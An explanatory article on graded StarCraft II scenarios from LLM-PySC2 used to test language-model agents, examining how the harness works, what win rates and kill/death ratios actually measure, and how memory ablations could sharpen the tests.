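# Graded StarCraft II tasks as tests of language-model agents

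## How a language model plays a timed StarCraft II task

Graded StarCraft II tasks are short scenarios in a strategy video game. Researchers use them to test language models as agents, meaning systems that act over many steps instead of answering one question. Each task gives the model some units to command, a time limit and a victory condition, which is the rule the game uses to decide whether the model has won, without a human judge. The designers give each task a skill label, which names the ability they mean to test, and build it at several difficulty levels. A program called the harness describes the game to the model and carries out the model's orders.

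Eight tasks of this kind come from *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Nankai University and China's National University of Defense Technology. A later version (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The scores in the earlier paper are now out of date, since they come from models of 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks have not aged in the same way, because whether a win shows the ability a task is labelled as testing depends on the task, however strong the model is.

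### The game, and the idea of cutting it up

In a full game of StarCraft II, two players usually face each other on one map. Each player gathers minerals and gas, constructs production buildings, builds an army and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, *StarCraft II*, 2017). Workers gather the resources and construct the buildings. They are cheap and fight badly. Raiding them is a standard tactic because a player who loses workers loses income. Army units do the fighting, and many have a unit ability, a special action the player has to trigger. For example, the Stalker, a walking unit that shoots from a distance, can "Blink", or teleport a short distance. Players normally see only the parts of the map where they have units, and "fog of war" hides the rest. The three playable races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, have different units and buildings.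 In all eight LLM-PySC2 tasks, the model commands Protoss units against Zerg.

Testing one skill at a time in this game goes back to 2017, when DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, released the StarCraft II Learning Environment. It included PySC2, the Python toolkit on which Li and colleagues later built, and seven mini-games with fixed time limits and their own scoring rules. In one, nine marines fight four Roaches, and the player gains ten points per Roach killed and loses one per marine lost. In another, the player earns points for training marines from a small base. The learning agents that Vinyals and colleagues trained never won a full game against the easiest scripted opponent built into StarCraft II, but they played the mini-games about as well as a human novice. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a DeepMind agent outscored a human grandmaster on four of the seven.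 There is reason to read such scores with care, because one of the 2017 baselines beat a human tester on the Roach fight without any training. Vinyals and colleagues generated many neural networks with random weights and kept the one that scored best. It averaged 51 points on that mini-game, against 41 for DeepMind's own human game tester and 215 for the grandmaster.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) narrowed the idea to small battles. Its benchmark, SMAC, has no economy. A separate learning agent controls each unit and sees only a circle around it, while the built-in opponent commands the enemy army. The battles test how well the agents move individual units and choose their targets, for example to concentrate fire or to retreat while shooting. Li and colleagues adapted several SMAC battles for language models, then added eight tasks of their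 own to put more weight on understanding the situation and on larger decisions.

### One decision step

LLM-PySC2 divides play into steps, and the language model takes part in only half of each. First, a scripted controller moves the camera, assigns newly trained units to groups and finds work for idle workers, so that the model doesn't have to use its replies for these routine tasks. The controller then records what each team of units can see, and the harness turns the record into text.

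For a team in a fight, that text contains the game time and the position and health of the team's units and of nearby friends and enemies. Every unit has a tag, a hexadecimal number that the model can use to refer to it. The text then gives the events and actions of the previous step, some game knowledge about the units in view, messages from other agents, the list of valid actions and the task. The record of the previous step can include failures. In one sample reply, the model notes that its last attempt to put up a building failed. Images of the game screen and of simplified maps are also available, with added lines that help a model read coordinates.

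Here is an invented and much shortened observation, for two Stalkers facing two Roaches:

```
Time: 0:14
Team Stalker-1
  Stalker  tag 0x1001  screen [11, 12]  health 40 (25%)
  Stalker  tag 0x1002  screen [13, 12]  health 160 (100%)
Nearby enemy units
  Roach    tag 0x2001  screen [11, 17]  distance 5  health 58 (40%)
  Roach    tag 0x2002  screen [14, 18]  distance 6  health 145 (100%)
Last step: 0x1001 was attacked, health -32
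Knowledge: Blink teleports a Stalker a short distance. Often used
  to chase an enemy or to pull back an injured unit.
Messages: none
Valid actions: <Attack_Unit(tag)>  <Move_Screen(screen)>
  <Select_Unit_Attack_Unit(tag, tag)>
  <Select_Unit_Blink_Screen(tag, screen)>
Task: defeat the enemy units. No more than 3 actions,
  for the following 1.0 seconds.
```

The model has to return an analysis and then a list of actions. A sensible reply would be:

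```
Analysis: One Stalker is close to death and one Roach is weak.
  Pull the hurt Stalker out of range, shoot the weak Roach.
Actions:
  Team Stalker-1:
    <Select_Unit_Blink_Screen(0x1001, [11, 5])>
    <Select_Unit_Attack_Unit(0x1002, 0x2001)>
```

The harness finds the "Actions" part of the reply, extracts each action's name and arguments, and looks up the matching PySC2 functions. The first line above becomes two game commands, one that draws a selection box around the Stalker with that tag and one that makes it Blink to the given point. The second becomes a selection and an attack on the spot where the Roach stands. The shorter order `<Attack_Unit(0x2001)>` would go to the whole team, so it would also send the hurt Stalker back into the fight. Before sending any commands, the controller returns the camera to its position during the observation, because the same screen coordinates would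 point to a different place on the map from another camera position. It carries out the first action at once and queues the others.

What a score can mean depends partly on how much help the harness provides. Every observation includes the relevant facts, so the model doesn't need to remember from its training what a Stalker does. The published prompt rules for combat agents also include the tactic of concentrating all teams' fire on one enemy, preferably the most valuable, the most vulnerable or the closest. A model that focuses its fire may therefore be following an instruction rather than working out the principle itself. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the models or write special prompts to help them win, but even the default prompt contains some guidance.

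The model also has to reply in a form the harness can use. Its replies must follow the right syntax, with angle brackets around each action, and keep two coordinate systems apart, one for the screen and one for the small overview map. In one example from a full game, an agent with two Zealots (Protoss melee units) wanted to attack an enemy Sentry but entered the Sentry's tag as both attacker and target. A player cannot give orders to enemy units, so the order was useless even if the plan was good. Li and colleagues report that the models could generate actions in the correct form, which suggests that syntax alone does not explain the poor results. Mistakes like the doubled tag could still be part of the explanation, because they can occur in correctly formed actions.

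In tasks 1 to 4, a single language-model agent commands everything. In tasks 5 to 8, each of several agents commands different unit types; for example, one commands the Stalkers and another the Sentries. The agents communicate through the same kind of actions as combat orders. `<MessageTo(...)>` sends text to one agent or to a channel, and `<ListenTo(...)>` subscribes to a channel. The harness delivers messages only after it has collected the replies, so agents read them one step late and have to agree on a joint attack a step ahead.

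### Whether the clock runs while the model thinks

Judging by the rollout algorithm in Li and colleagues' appendix, the game appears to pause while the model composes its answer, which would mean the one-minute limit doesn't test how fast the model replies. If the game kept running, a model that needed ten seconds per reply would get six decisions, and a faster one perhaps thirty.

In that algorithm, the harness sends every agent's observations to its model at the same time, using a separate thread for each. It checks every twentieth of a second whether the replies have come in. It translates the actions, delivers the messages and issues commands to the game only after all agents have replied. One slow model therefore delays all the others, and nothing inside the waiting loop advances the game.

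PySC2 runs StarCraft II through the game's programming interface, which has a real-time mode, in which the simulation advances on its own, and a stepped mode, in which it advances only when the players' programs request the next step. Stepping allowed Vinyals and colleagues to run the game at more than ten times normal speed in training, and it also allows a program to leave the game paused indefinitely. In stepped mode, the loop in LLM-PySC2 therefore keeps the game paused until the last reply arrives.

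The paper's sample logs fit this reading. In one full game, a Gateway (a Protoss production building) went from 64% to 87% complete between one decision and the next. In another sample, a Gateway advanced by 22% in a single step. Replies vary in length and arrival time, so progress per step should have varied too if the game had kept running while the model replied. Both observations look like steps of a fixed length in game time, though two are not much evidence.

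In the conference version, Li and colleagues call their query architecture "asynchronous". The word appears to mean that the agents send their queries in parallel, which keeps the waiting time roughly constant however many agents take part. It does not imply that the enemy moves while the agents wait.

The time limit is measured on the game's own clock, not in wall-clock time. A model could take ten seconds over each of sixty replies, ten minutes in all, and still finish a one-minute task within the limit. Reply speed matters only if the model exceeds the harness's timeout. The harness then retries a limited number of times, with growing pauses, before falling back on a default action, so a failed connection can make the model lose a turn. The scores are therefore very weak evidence of whether a model could play against an opponent who does not wait.

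What the limit does ration is the number of decisions. The sample prompt for task 2 allows each team no more than three actions, for "the following 1.0 seconds". At that pace a minute of game time holds

$$60 \text{ seconds} \times 1 \text{ decision per second} = 60 \text{ decisions},$$

and at most 180 actions per team. This is an upper bound, since camera movements and selections may use up some game time as well. It is also specific to that prompt: a sample prompt from a full game gives the same three actions for ten seconds, which would leave six decisions a minute.

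A rate of 180 actions a minute is respectable by human standards. Vinyals and colleagues put people at between 30 and 300, and let their own learning agents act about 180 times a minute as a fair match for an intermediate player. But those agents observed the game before every action. The language model observes it only 60 times a minute and has to commit up to three orders each time, so it cannot correct the second order when the first goes wrong. The harness therefore puts the model at a real disadvantage in fights where units die within a second or two.

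### The eight tasks

The table lists the tasks at level 1, the easiest of three difficulty levels. The higher levels add enemies or remove advantages. Li and colleagues call the skill label the "evaluated aspect" and unit abilities "unit skills".

| Task | Model's units | Enemy | Time limit | Victory condition | Skill label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 Adepts | 2 Queens, 12 Drones | 1 min | Kill at least 7 workers | Task understanding, unit abilities |
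| 2 | 3 Phoenixes | 2 Queens, 12 Drones | 1 min | Kill at least 7 workers | Task understanding, unit abilities |
| 3 | 6 Stalkers, helped by 1 Photon Cannon | 4 × 2 Overlord transports with several Zerglings or Banelings | 1 min | Defend against all the airdrops and save more than 6 workers | Task understanding, memory |
| 4 | 12 Stalkers | 15 Roaches, 1 Ravager | 1 min | Defeat the enemy units | Unit abilities, multi-agent cooperation |
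| 5 | 2 Colossi, 3 Disruptors, 4 Sentries, 12 Stalkers | 24 Roaches, 9 Ravagers, 2 Queens | 1 min | Defeat the enemy units | Unit abilities, multi-agent cooperation |
| 6 | 1 Archon, 6 High Templar, 4 Sentries, 12 Stalkers | 64 Zerglings, 32 Banelings, 1 Ultralisk | 1 min | Defeat the enemy units | Unit abilities, multi-agent cooperation |
| 7 | 1 Mothership, 3 Carriers, 3 Tempests, 6 Void Rays, 12 Stalkers | 18 Hydralisks, 7 Corruptors, 4 Brood Lords, 3 Vipers | 1 min | Defeat the enemy units | Unit abilities, multi-agent cooperation |
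| 8 | 2 Warp Prisms, 8 Warp Gates, 12 Stalkers, 1,600 minerals | 15 Roaches, 3 Ravagers, 4 Queens | 1.5 min | Defeat the enemy units and kill at least 7 workers | Unit abilities, multi-agent cooperation, communication, planning |

Drones are the Zerg workers, and Queens are slow units that defend them. Roaches, Ravagers and Hydralisks are ground units that shoot. Zerglings are small, fast and numerous, and Banelings explode on contact. The Photon Cannon is a fixed gun. Warp Gates are buildings that produce units at a distance, and those units can appear at a Warp Prism, which is a flying transport. The paper's list of difficulty levels includes a single Ravager in task 4, but its list of units omits it.

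Task 4 is labelled "multi-agent cooperation" although only one agent plays it. More generally, the last two columns of the table show four victory conditions and four sets of labels across the eight tasks, and the two always change together. Tasks 1 and 2 share both, as do tasks 4 to 7. If a model does well on task 1 and badly on task 4, it may understand tasks but be unable to cooperate, going by the labels, or it may be able to hunt down workers but unable to win a battle. The table can't separate these explanations, so the evidence has to come from what the models did inside each task.

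### Win rate and kill/death ratio

Li and colleagues report two numbers for each model and task. The win rate, which Samvelyan and colleagues also use for SMAC, is

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{games won}}{\text{games played}},$$

where winning means meeting the victory condition within the time limit. The kill/death ratio compares losses by what the units cost to produce:

$$\text{kill/death ratio} = \frac{\text{resource value of enemy units destroyed}}{\text{resource value of own units lost}}.$$

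The ratio gives some information even when the win rate is zero, because an army that loses narrowly scores higher than one that achieves nothing. It suits the battles in tasks 4 to 7, where the only aim is to destroy the enemy while losing little, but it suits the worker raids less well. If minerals and gas count equally, an Adept is worth 125 resources and a Drone 50. A model that kills seven Drones in task 1 and loses both Adepts wins with a ratio of 350 to 250, or 1.4, while a model that kills six Drones and loses neither Adept fails the task despite an infinite ratio.

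## Killing seven workers in a minute with two kinds of unit

Tasks 1 and 2 come close to a natural experiment. They have the same enemy, time limit, victory condition and skill labels, and differ only in the model's own units, which are two Adepts in task 1 and three Phoenixes in task 2. If the labels are a good guide to what the tasks measure, a model that does well on one task should do reasonably well on the other, but the level-1 results that Li and colleagues report are far from this pattern.

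| Model | Task 1 (Adepts): win rate | Task 1: kill/death ratio | Task 2 (Phoenixes): win rate | Task 2: kill/death ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90% | 2.19 | 10% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 2.27 | 10% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 1.67 | 0% | 0.16 |
| o1-mini | 60% | 1.36 | 0% | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 1.23 | 4% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30% | 0.70 | 0% | 0.10 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 30% | 0.78 | 5% | 0.21 |
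| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 0.36 | 0% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 0.28 | 5% | 0.12 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo played each task 50 times and the other models played each 20 times, so a 10% win rate for one of the others means two wins. Together, the models won 105 of 210 games with the Adepts and 8 of 210 with the Phoenixes. The individual percentages are rough, but luck can't plausibly explain the gap between those totals.

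Task 1 separates the models well. Among the three Llama models, for example, the win rate rises with size, from 5% to 15% to 30%. Task 2 is so hard that nearly all models get the same score, which is called a floor effect. Claude 3 Haiku won eighteen games with the Adepts and two with the Phoenixes, while Llama 3.1 8B won one with each.

The kill/death ratios need some care here, because a Phoenix costs 250 resources, twice as much as an Adept. Killing seven Drones and losing the whole force, which gives a ratio of 1.4 in task 1, gives only 350/750 ≈ 0.47 in task 2. The ratios are still useful for estimating how close the losing models came. A model can't lose more than three Phoenixes, so the average number of Drones it killed per game is at most

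$$\frac{\text{ratio} \times 750}{50} = 15 \times \text{ratio}.$$

The ratio is equivalent to about three Drones for GLM-4-Plus, which has the highest ratio on task 2, and fewer than one for o1-mini. Failed attempts with Phoenixes therefore typically killed fewer than six Drones.

### Lifting a worker before shooting it

Phoenixes are flying units that can shoot only other flying units, and Drones are on the ground. To kill a Drone, a Phoenix has to use its Graviton Beam ability, which lifts a single ground unit and holds it in the air. Other Phoenixes can then shoot the Drone, but the one holding the beam cannot move or attack. With three Phoenixes, the natural routine is for one to lift a Drone while the other two shoot it, then repeat with the next. A Drone has 40 health, and two Phoenixes can destroy a lifted one in about a second. Seven repetitions fit easily into a minute if the Phoenixes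 survive.

Li and colleagues print in full one decision from task 2, made 19 seconds into the game. The three Phoenixes have 40%, 86% and 30% of their health left. Nine Drones are in view, and both Queens are unhurt. In the previous step, the agent lifted a Drone and killed it. Each lift uses 50 energy, and the Phoenixes have enough energy for ten more. Graviton Beam, the ability that lifts units, is on the list of valid actions, and the prompt includes the advice that abilities should usually come before attacks and movement.

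The model's analysis starts sensibly. It decides to go for the nearest Drones and to ignore the Queens and the Hatchery, the main Zerg building. Then it orders the team to attack three Drones in turn, without lifting any of them. All three are on the ground, so the orders can't hurt them. Orders with a better chance would have been:

```
<Select_Phoenix_Ability_GravitonBeam_Unit(0x100040001, 0x101280001)>
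<Select_Unit_Attack_Unit(0x1005c0001, 0x101280001)>
<Select_Unit_Attack_Unit(0x100400001, 0x101280001)>
```

Here the healthiest Phoenix lifts the nearest Drone and the other two shoot it, which takes all three actions the prompt allows per step.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agent did not realise that the beam is what makes Drones attackable, even though it had just used the beam successfully. In a caption they write that the model forgot to use it. This may be literally true, because each query consists of a system prompt, a worked example and the current observation, with no transcript of earlier steps. The harness can add a record of the previous step to the observation, but the observation printed for this decision doesn't have one. The record may have been cut, since the printed text is abridged in other places. If there was no record, nothing in the model's input showed that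 it had killed a Drone a second earlier, or how. It would have had to work out the lifting rule again at every step, and each failure would have given the Queens another second to fire unopposed.

The paper lists this decision among its examples of hallucination, the production of false content by a model. The term fits one line of the reply, which states that a Phoenix "is being healed" although nothing in the observation supports this. The more damaging mistake is that the model leaves out a necessary step, even though its goal is right.

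In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that models also made the opposite mistake and overused Graviton Beam in task 2, although the prompt includes the fact that a Phoenix can't move or attack while using it. With only three Phoenixes, two simultaneous lifts leave one to shoot, and three leave none. A model can therefore lose by lifting too rarely or too much, and either loss counts the same in the win rate.

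Another possible explanation is that task 2 is a harder fight. Queens can shoot at flying units from further away than at ground units, and in the printed example the Phoenixes had lost about half their combined health after 19 seconds. Li and colleagues give no score for a human or a scripted player, so it is unclear how often a competent player would win. The omitted lifts are enough to explain why a model loses, but a model that always lifted correctly might still win less often than Claude 3 Haiku did with the Adepts.

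### Winning with Adepts without using the shade

Adepts also have a unit ability. An Adept can send out a "shade", an image of itself that can move but can't attack or be damaged by enemies. After seven seconds the Adept teleports to the shade, unless the player cancels the jump. In task 1, the player can keep the Adepts out of the Queens' range and steer the shades past the Queens to the Drones, so that the Adepts arrive there unhurt. Li and colleagues show this as the correct strategy and contrast it with games in which the model walks the Adepts straight into the enemy base and they take damage on the way in.

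Walking in is a worse plan, but it can still work. Adepts shoot at ground units and do extra damage to "light" units, a class that includes Drones. The game knowledge in the prompts puts an Adept's damage against light units at 9 per second, and at level 1 an upgrade makes Adepts attack 45% faster. Seven Drones have 280 health between them, so two Adepts need roughly

$$\frac{280}{2 \times 9 \times 1.45} \approx 11 \text{ seconds}$$

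of shooting. Most of the minute is left for walking, chasing Drones that run away and missing a few opportunities. A model that never touches the shade can win task 1 if its Adepts live long enough. In task 2, a model that never uses the beam can't kill a single Drone.

The main difference between the two tasks seems to be that the unit ability is helpful in task 1 but required in task 2, and their shared label doesn't reflect this. A 90% win rate on task 1 is decent evidence that Claude 3 Haiku could find the workers and attack them. It is weak evidence about the model's use of unit abilities, because Li and colleagues don't report how many of the wins involved the shade.

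In *HLSMAC* (2025), a later benchmark of StarCraft II scenarios built around particular stratagems, one learning algorithm won 93% of its games in a scenario, but replays showed that it hadn't followed the intended stratagem. The benchmark therefore uses other measures alongside win rate. GPT-3.5 agents, run through the LLM-PySC2 harness, failed in every HLSMAC scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo won 58% of its games in task 1, so a respectable score there evidently doesn't carry over to scenarios that need a more specific plan, though those scenarios may also be harder in other ways.

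### The winning rule is missing from the instruction

The other label on both tasks is task understanding, but the prompt in the printed example from task 2 doesn't fully state the task. The model's instruction is to "Kill as much as enemy Drones as possible until all units dead." This omits the threshold of seven and the one-minute limit, and it isn't clear whose units have to be dead. The prompt also includes a reminder that the task is the most important information and that all decisions must serve it. A model that follows this advice is working towards a different goal from the one the game checks.

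This probably matters very little in most situations. Whether the goal is to kill as many Drones as possible or to kill seven in a minute, a sensible player will start at once, ignore the Queens where possible and keep going. Extra kills after the seventh do no harm. The phrase "until all units dead" suggests that losing the Phoenixes is acceptable, which suits a short raid.

The written instruction and the victory condition can favor different tactics. Protoss units have shields that recover out of combat, so with no deadline, a good plan would be to kill one or two Drones, fly out of range, wait for the shields to recover and come back. Over several minutes, that could kill all twelve. It would be excellent play under the written instruction but would lose under the victory condition. The tactics also differ when a player has killed six Drones and has one badly damaged Phoenix left. A player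 who knows the rule should risk the Phoenix for the seventh kill, while one who doesn't might reasonably pull it back.

In the printed example, the model wrote that eliminating nearby Drones quickly was the best course, which is also right under the hidden rule, but then gave orders that couldn't achieve it. The missing threshold therefore doesn't explain this failure. It probably doesn't explain many of the others either, since the models averaged at most about three kills a game.

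If the prompt leaves out the rule for winning, "task understanding" can't mean understanding that rule. It could mean recognising that the targets are Drones rather than Queens, but that is easy because the instruction names Drones and emphasises the word with asterisks. The model in the example recognised this and still failed. The label could also mean understanding what the task requires in practice, such as lifting Drones before shooting them. That skill is more interesting, but it is hard to distinguish from knowing how to use a unit ability, which is the other label.

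It is less certain that task 1 has the same gap, because Li and colleagues don't print its prompt. The only Adept prompt they print is from a full game and doesn't mention workers; the team's task there is to fight enemies, support allies and follow the commander's orders. Tasks 1 and 2 share a victory condition, so their instructions probably have similar wording. But if the prompt for task 1 did include the threshold, part of the difference in scores could come from the wording.

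The Adept agent may have had another advantage. In the full-game setup, its role description says it is responsible for "infiltrating the enemy's rear" and disrupting economic production, which nearly describes how to win task 1. If the harness used the same description in task 1, the model got a strong hint about its targets before the task line. The code is public, so anyone running the tasks can check both points.

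### Changes that would separate the explanations

The easiest change is to state in the prompt that winning requires killing at least 7 of the 12 Drones within 60 seconds of game time. This would probably change little on task 2 but might matter more on task 1, where some models were closer to the threshold. By the same arithmetic as before, with two Adepts at 125 resources each, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratio of 1.23 corresponds to at most about six Drones a game, so it may have lost some games by only a Drone or two. If its win rate rose once the prompt included the threshold, the original score partly measured whether the model guessed the rule.

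A more informative change for task 2 is to turn the lifting rule into an instruction to lift one Drone with one Phoenix, then shoot it with the other two. The harness's combat prompt already contains a rule about concentrating fire, so there is a precedent. If wins rose sharply, it would mean the models could already give the right orders but had failed to work out, or to keep applying, what the unit description implied. The instruction would need to specify that only one Phoenix lifts, because a reminder to lift first could encourage models to lift with all three.

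If the instruction didn't help, the next test could be a single action that lifts a Drone with one Phoenix and orders the others to attack it. The harness already bundles commands this way for producing a unit at a distance, where one action selects the Warp Gates, moves the camera and places the unit. If wins rose with the bundled action but not with the written rule, that would suggest that the models had trouble turning the method into separate orders for the right units, rather than lacking the method itself. The bundled action would help locate the fault, but it would be a poor test of unit abilities because the harness would handle most of the steps. If wins stayed near zero even then, the Queens would be the most likely cause, and a scripted player using the same routine could show whether the task can be won at a reasonable rate.

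Testing the forgetting explanation requires comparing runs with and without a plain record of the last step in the observation, such as "you lifted this Drone and killed it". Task 1 also needs an ablation, in which the same models repeat the test with the shade removed from the list of valid actions. If Claude 3 Haiku still won about 90% of its games, the shade contributed little to its original score.

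Some of this wouldn't require new games. Anyone with the saved replies from the original runs could count how often each model ordered an attack on a Drone that was still on the ground, how often it used all three beams at once, and how many of the wins with Adepts involved a shade.

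## Defending against airdrops as a test of memory

In task 3, the model protects workers instead of attacking them. It has six Stalkers, one Photon Cannon and one minute to stop every Zerg airdrop and save more than six workers. Task 3 is the only one of the eight tasks with memory in its label.

There is some reason to call this task a test of memory. The enemy force is "4 × 2" transports, which probably means four drops of two transports each. Fog of war hides whatever the Stalkers can't see, so it would help to remember where earlier drops came from, which transports have already unloaded, and whether one that flew out of view still has troops on board.

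### What the model has to remember with

The model has nowhere to keep this information because, as in task 2, it never sees its earlier replies. If it writes at second 12 that two transports escaped to the north, it can't read that note at second 13.

The printed observations contain no history except a record of the previous step's orders and events, which Li and colleagues apparently count as "short-term memory". If task 3 uses the same one-second steps as the sample prompt for task 2, the record covers one second out of sixty. A transport that appeared five seconds ago and then left would be in neither the record nor the list of nearby enemies.

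In the multi-agent tasks, an agent might get around this by posting notes to a channel it also listens to. Task 3 has only one agent, and the printed prompt from task 2, another single-agent task, includes no communication actions.

A win on task 3 therefore can't show that a model remembered anything for more than about a second. It may not show even that, because a defender can see most of what matters. Zerglings attacking the workers are in view, and a transport disappears from the list of enemies once the Stalkers shoot it down, so the model doesn't need to remember that it's gone.

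The higher difficulty levels don't add to the memory load either, though they make the fight harder. Level 2 makes the transports faster, which may even shorten the time between seeing a threat and having to respond to it. Level 3 also removes the Photon Cannon. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model with published scores at all three levels, won 38% of its games at level 1, 5% at level 2 and 0% at level 3.

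### A different order of models

| Model | Task 3: win rate | Task 3: kill/death ratio | Task 1: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | infinite | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | about 3,000 | 30% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 100% | 153 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 58.9 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 14.9 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 5.25 | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 6.63 | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 3.46 | 70% |

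GPT-4o did well on both tasks, but the other models that were good at raiding were bad at defending. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo each won more than half their games on task 1 and at most 40% on task 3. The four models that won 30% or less on task 1 all won at least 75% on task 3. The rank correlation between the two tasks is about −0.25, on a scale from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. With eight models, that is compatible with no relationship, but it is far below what we would expect if both tasks mainly measured general ability.

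One explanation is that the tasks test different skills. Task 1 requires finding a way into an enemy base, while task 3 requires responding to several threats and staying near the workers. Results from the three Llama models give this some support, since the larger ones did better on both tasks, so something that improves with size seems to help with defending too.

The other explanation is that some models have a default behavior that happens to win here. In StarCraft II, Photon Cannons and army units without orders automatically shoot at enemies that come within range. A model that issues few useful orders might leave its Stalkers beside the workers, which is roughly where they should be. A more active model might send all six after one transport while another unloads behind them. These habits would have the opposite effect in task 1, where units left at home kill nothing.

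The default-behavior explanation fits the overall pattern better, especially the 75% win rate of Llama 3.1 8B, which won one game in twenty on each of the first two tasks. It is still a guess, because Li and colleagues don't report what happens when nobody gives any orders. That control would be easy to run, since it needs no language model. If six idle Stalkers won nearly every game, a score of 100% would be weak evidence of a model's ability, and GPT-4o mini's score of zero would mean that its orders did harm. If they usually lost, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate would be stronger evidence that its orders helped.

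Level 1 of the task is also too easy to separate the best models. Three of them won all 20 games and a fourth won 19. Another problem is that the victory condition combines two requirements in a single result. GPT-4o mini might have missed one transport every time, or it might have stopped them all but lost too many workers, which would be a quite different failure.

### Dividing by almost nothing

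The kill/death ratios for this task run from 3.46 to infinity because a successful defender loses almost nothing, and the value of its losses is the denominator. Suppose the enemy force is worth 1,600 resources and the model destroys all of it. A Stalker costs 175, so the ratio depends on the losses as follows:

$$\text{two Stalkers lost: } \frac{1600}{350} \approx 4.6 \qquad \text{one lost: } \frac{1600}{175} \approx 9.1 \qquad \text{none lost: } \frac{1600}{0}$$

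The second Stalker changes the ratio by 4.5, while the first changes it from 9.1 to an undefined value, although both cost the same and matter about equally to the defence.

Combining several games makes this worse. If one Stalker is lost in one game and nothing is lost in another, the average of the two ratios is infinite, but dividing total kills by total losses gives 3,200/175 ≈ 18. Losing one Stalker over twenty such games would give 32,000/175 ≈ 183, so GLM-4-Plus's 153 could reflect roughly that rate of loss. The figure of about 3,000 for Llama 3.1 405B is harder to explain. It would require total losses of about 11 resources, when even a worker costs 50. Doubling the assumed value of the enemy force would still leave the losses below the cost of one worker. The number may come from the way the software handles a zero in the denominator, in which case its size doesn't measure how well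 the model played.

The ratio also leaves out most of the victory condition. GPT-4o mini destroyed about three and a half times as much as it lost but never won. The number of transports stopped and the number of workers alive at the end would be more useful measures, and neither requires dividing by the losses.

### What a memory test would need

The most direct test is to delete the history the harness supplies and see whether the score falls. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) does this with the board game Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a hidden grid. The text carried over from turn to turn includes the model's earlier shots in one condition and omits them in the other. With this record, at most 0.5% of the leading models' shots repeated earlier ones. Without it, 77% to 91% did, and Claude Opus's average number of hits fell from 6.75 to 0.375. Battleship clearly can't be played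 well without a record of past shots, and these models relied on the carried text for that record.

The same ablation on task 3 would remove the previous step's orders and events. If GPT-4o still won 20 games out of 20, the task wouldn't require even one second of memory. If its win rate fell, removing orders and events separately would help explain why, because a model can also use the record to detect that an order failed, which has little to do with remembering where the enemy came from.

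A better task would vary the delay between a cue and its use. For example, a transport could appear at a randomly chosen edge of the base, leave, and return to the same edge after 3, 10 or 30 seconds. Its second approach would be fast enough that only Stalkers already waiting there could stop it. The edge has to be random, or a fixed position would win every time. The task also needs a second attack elsewhere during the delay. Otherwise, the agent could send the Stalkers to the right edge at once and leave them there, and it wouldn't need to remember the edge. An agent that sees only the last step should then do no better than chance at any of the three delays, while one with a full transcript should do better if it can use what it has read.

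Agents with and without history should be compared across several models, because the same memory can affect them differently. *Poker Arena* (2026) gave three models either a summary of an earlier tournament or an empty memory, and reused the same game seeds so that both conditions started alike. With the summary, the GPT model's average result rose from 15 chips per session to 130, the Kimi model went from gaining 45 to losing 64, and the Claude model did slightly worse. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which uses a storytelling and guessing game, remembering the last three rounds helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made little or no difference to GPT-5's storytelling.

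Small samples weaken all such comparisons. With ten sessions per condition, none of the differences in *Poker Arena* was statistically significant at the 5% level. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), a game testbed in which researchers can switch memory layers on and off, an agent with stored skills won 6 games out of 10 and one without them won 3. If the skills had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise more than a third of the time.

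### EpicStar, with parts of its memory switched off

Wu and Hu (2026) ran a memory ablation in full games of StarCraft II in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*. They first presented their agent, EpicStar, at a 2025 workshop. It uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which are about as old as the models in LLM-PySC2. EpicStar plays Protoss against the game's built-in Zerg opponent at levels 5 and 6 out of 10. It chooses broad commands, such as training a unit or attacking, and scripts control the units.

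The agent has two kinds of memory. Its episodic memory is a bank of 4,592 records from five games that a rule-based program won against levels 6 and 7. Each record has a game time, an observation and an action. At each step, EpicStar finds the records from the same moment of game time, ranks them by how closely their observations match the current one, and takes the action from the best match. Its working memory holds four earlier observations from the current game, spaced 24 frames apart, which is about a second if these are the game's own frames. At intervals, the language model reads these observations and proposes new actions, which wait in a queue until the retrieved record provides no action. A component called contextual fusion links the two memories, partly by having the model describe the strategy behind the retrieved records and adding that description to the prompt.

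Wu and Hu tested most versions in 40 games at each level, four for every combination of five opponent styles and two maps. They ran the ablations with GPT-4o mini:

| Version | Level 5: games won | Level 6: games won |
|---|---|---|
| Full EpicStar | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Without exploration from working memory | 24 of 40 (60%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Without contextual fusion | 26 of 40 (65%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

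Both changes are in the expected direction, and the gaps are larger against the stronger opponent, but they are small in absolute terms. Without exploration, the agent won three fewer games at level 5 and five fewer at level 6. A gap at least as large as the one at level 6 would occur by chance about 29% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

A bigger problem is that this comparison does not isolate memory. The published algorithm calls the language model for new actions only in the exploration step, so switching that step off removes the model's own proposals as well as the four earlier observations. The remaining agent appears to replay the rule-based program's moves, matched to the current situation, and it won 60% of games at level 5. The full agent's extra wins could come from remembering the last few seconds or from having a language model suggest new actions. Keeping the model's calls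 and blanking out only the earlier observations would separate these two explanations.

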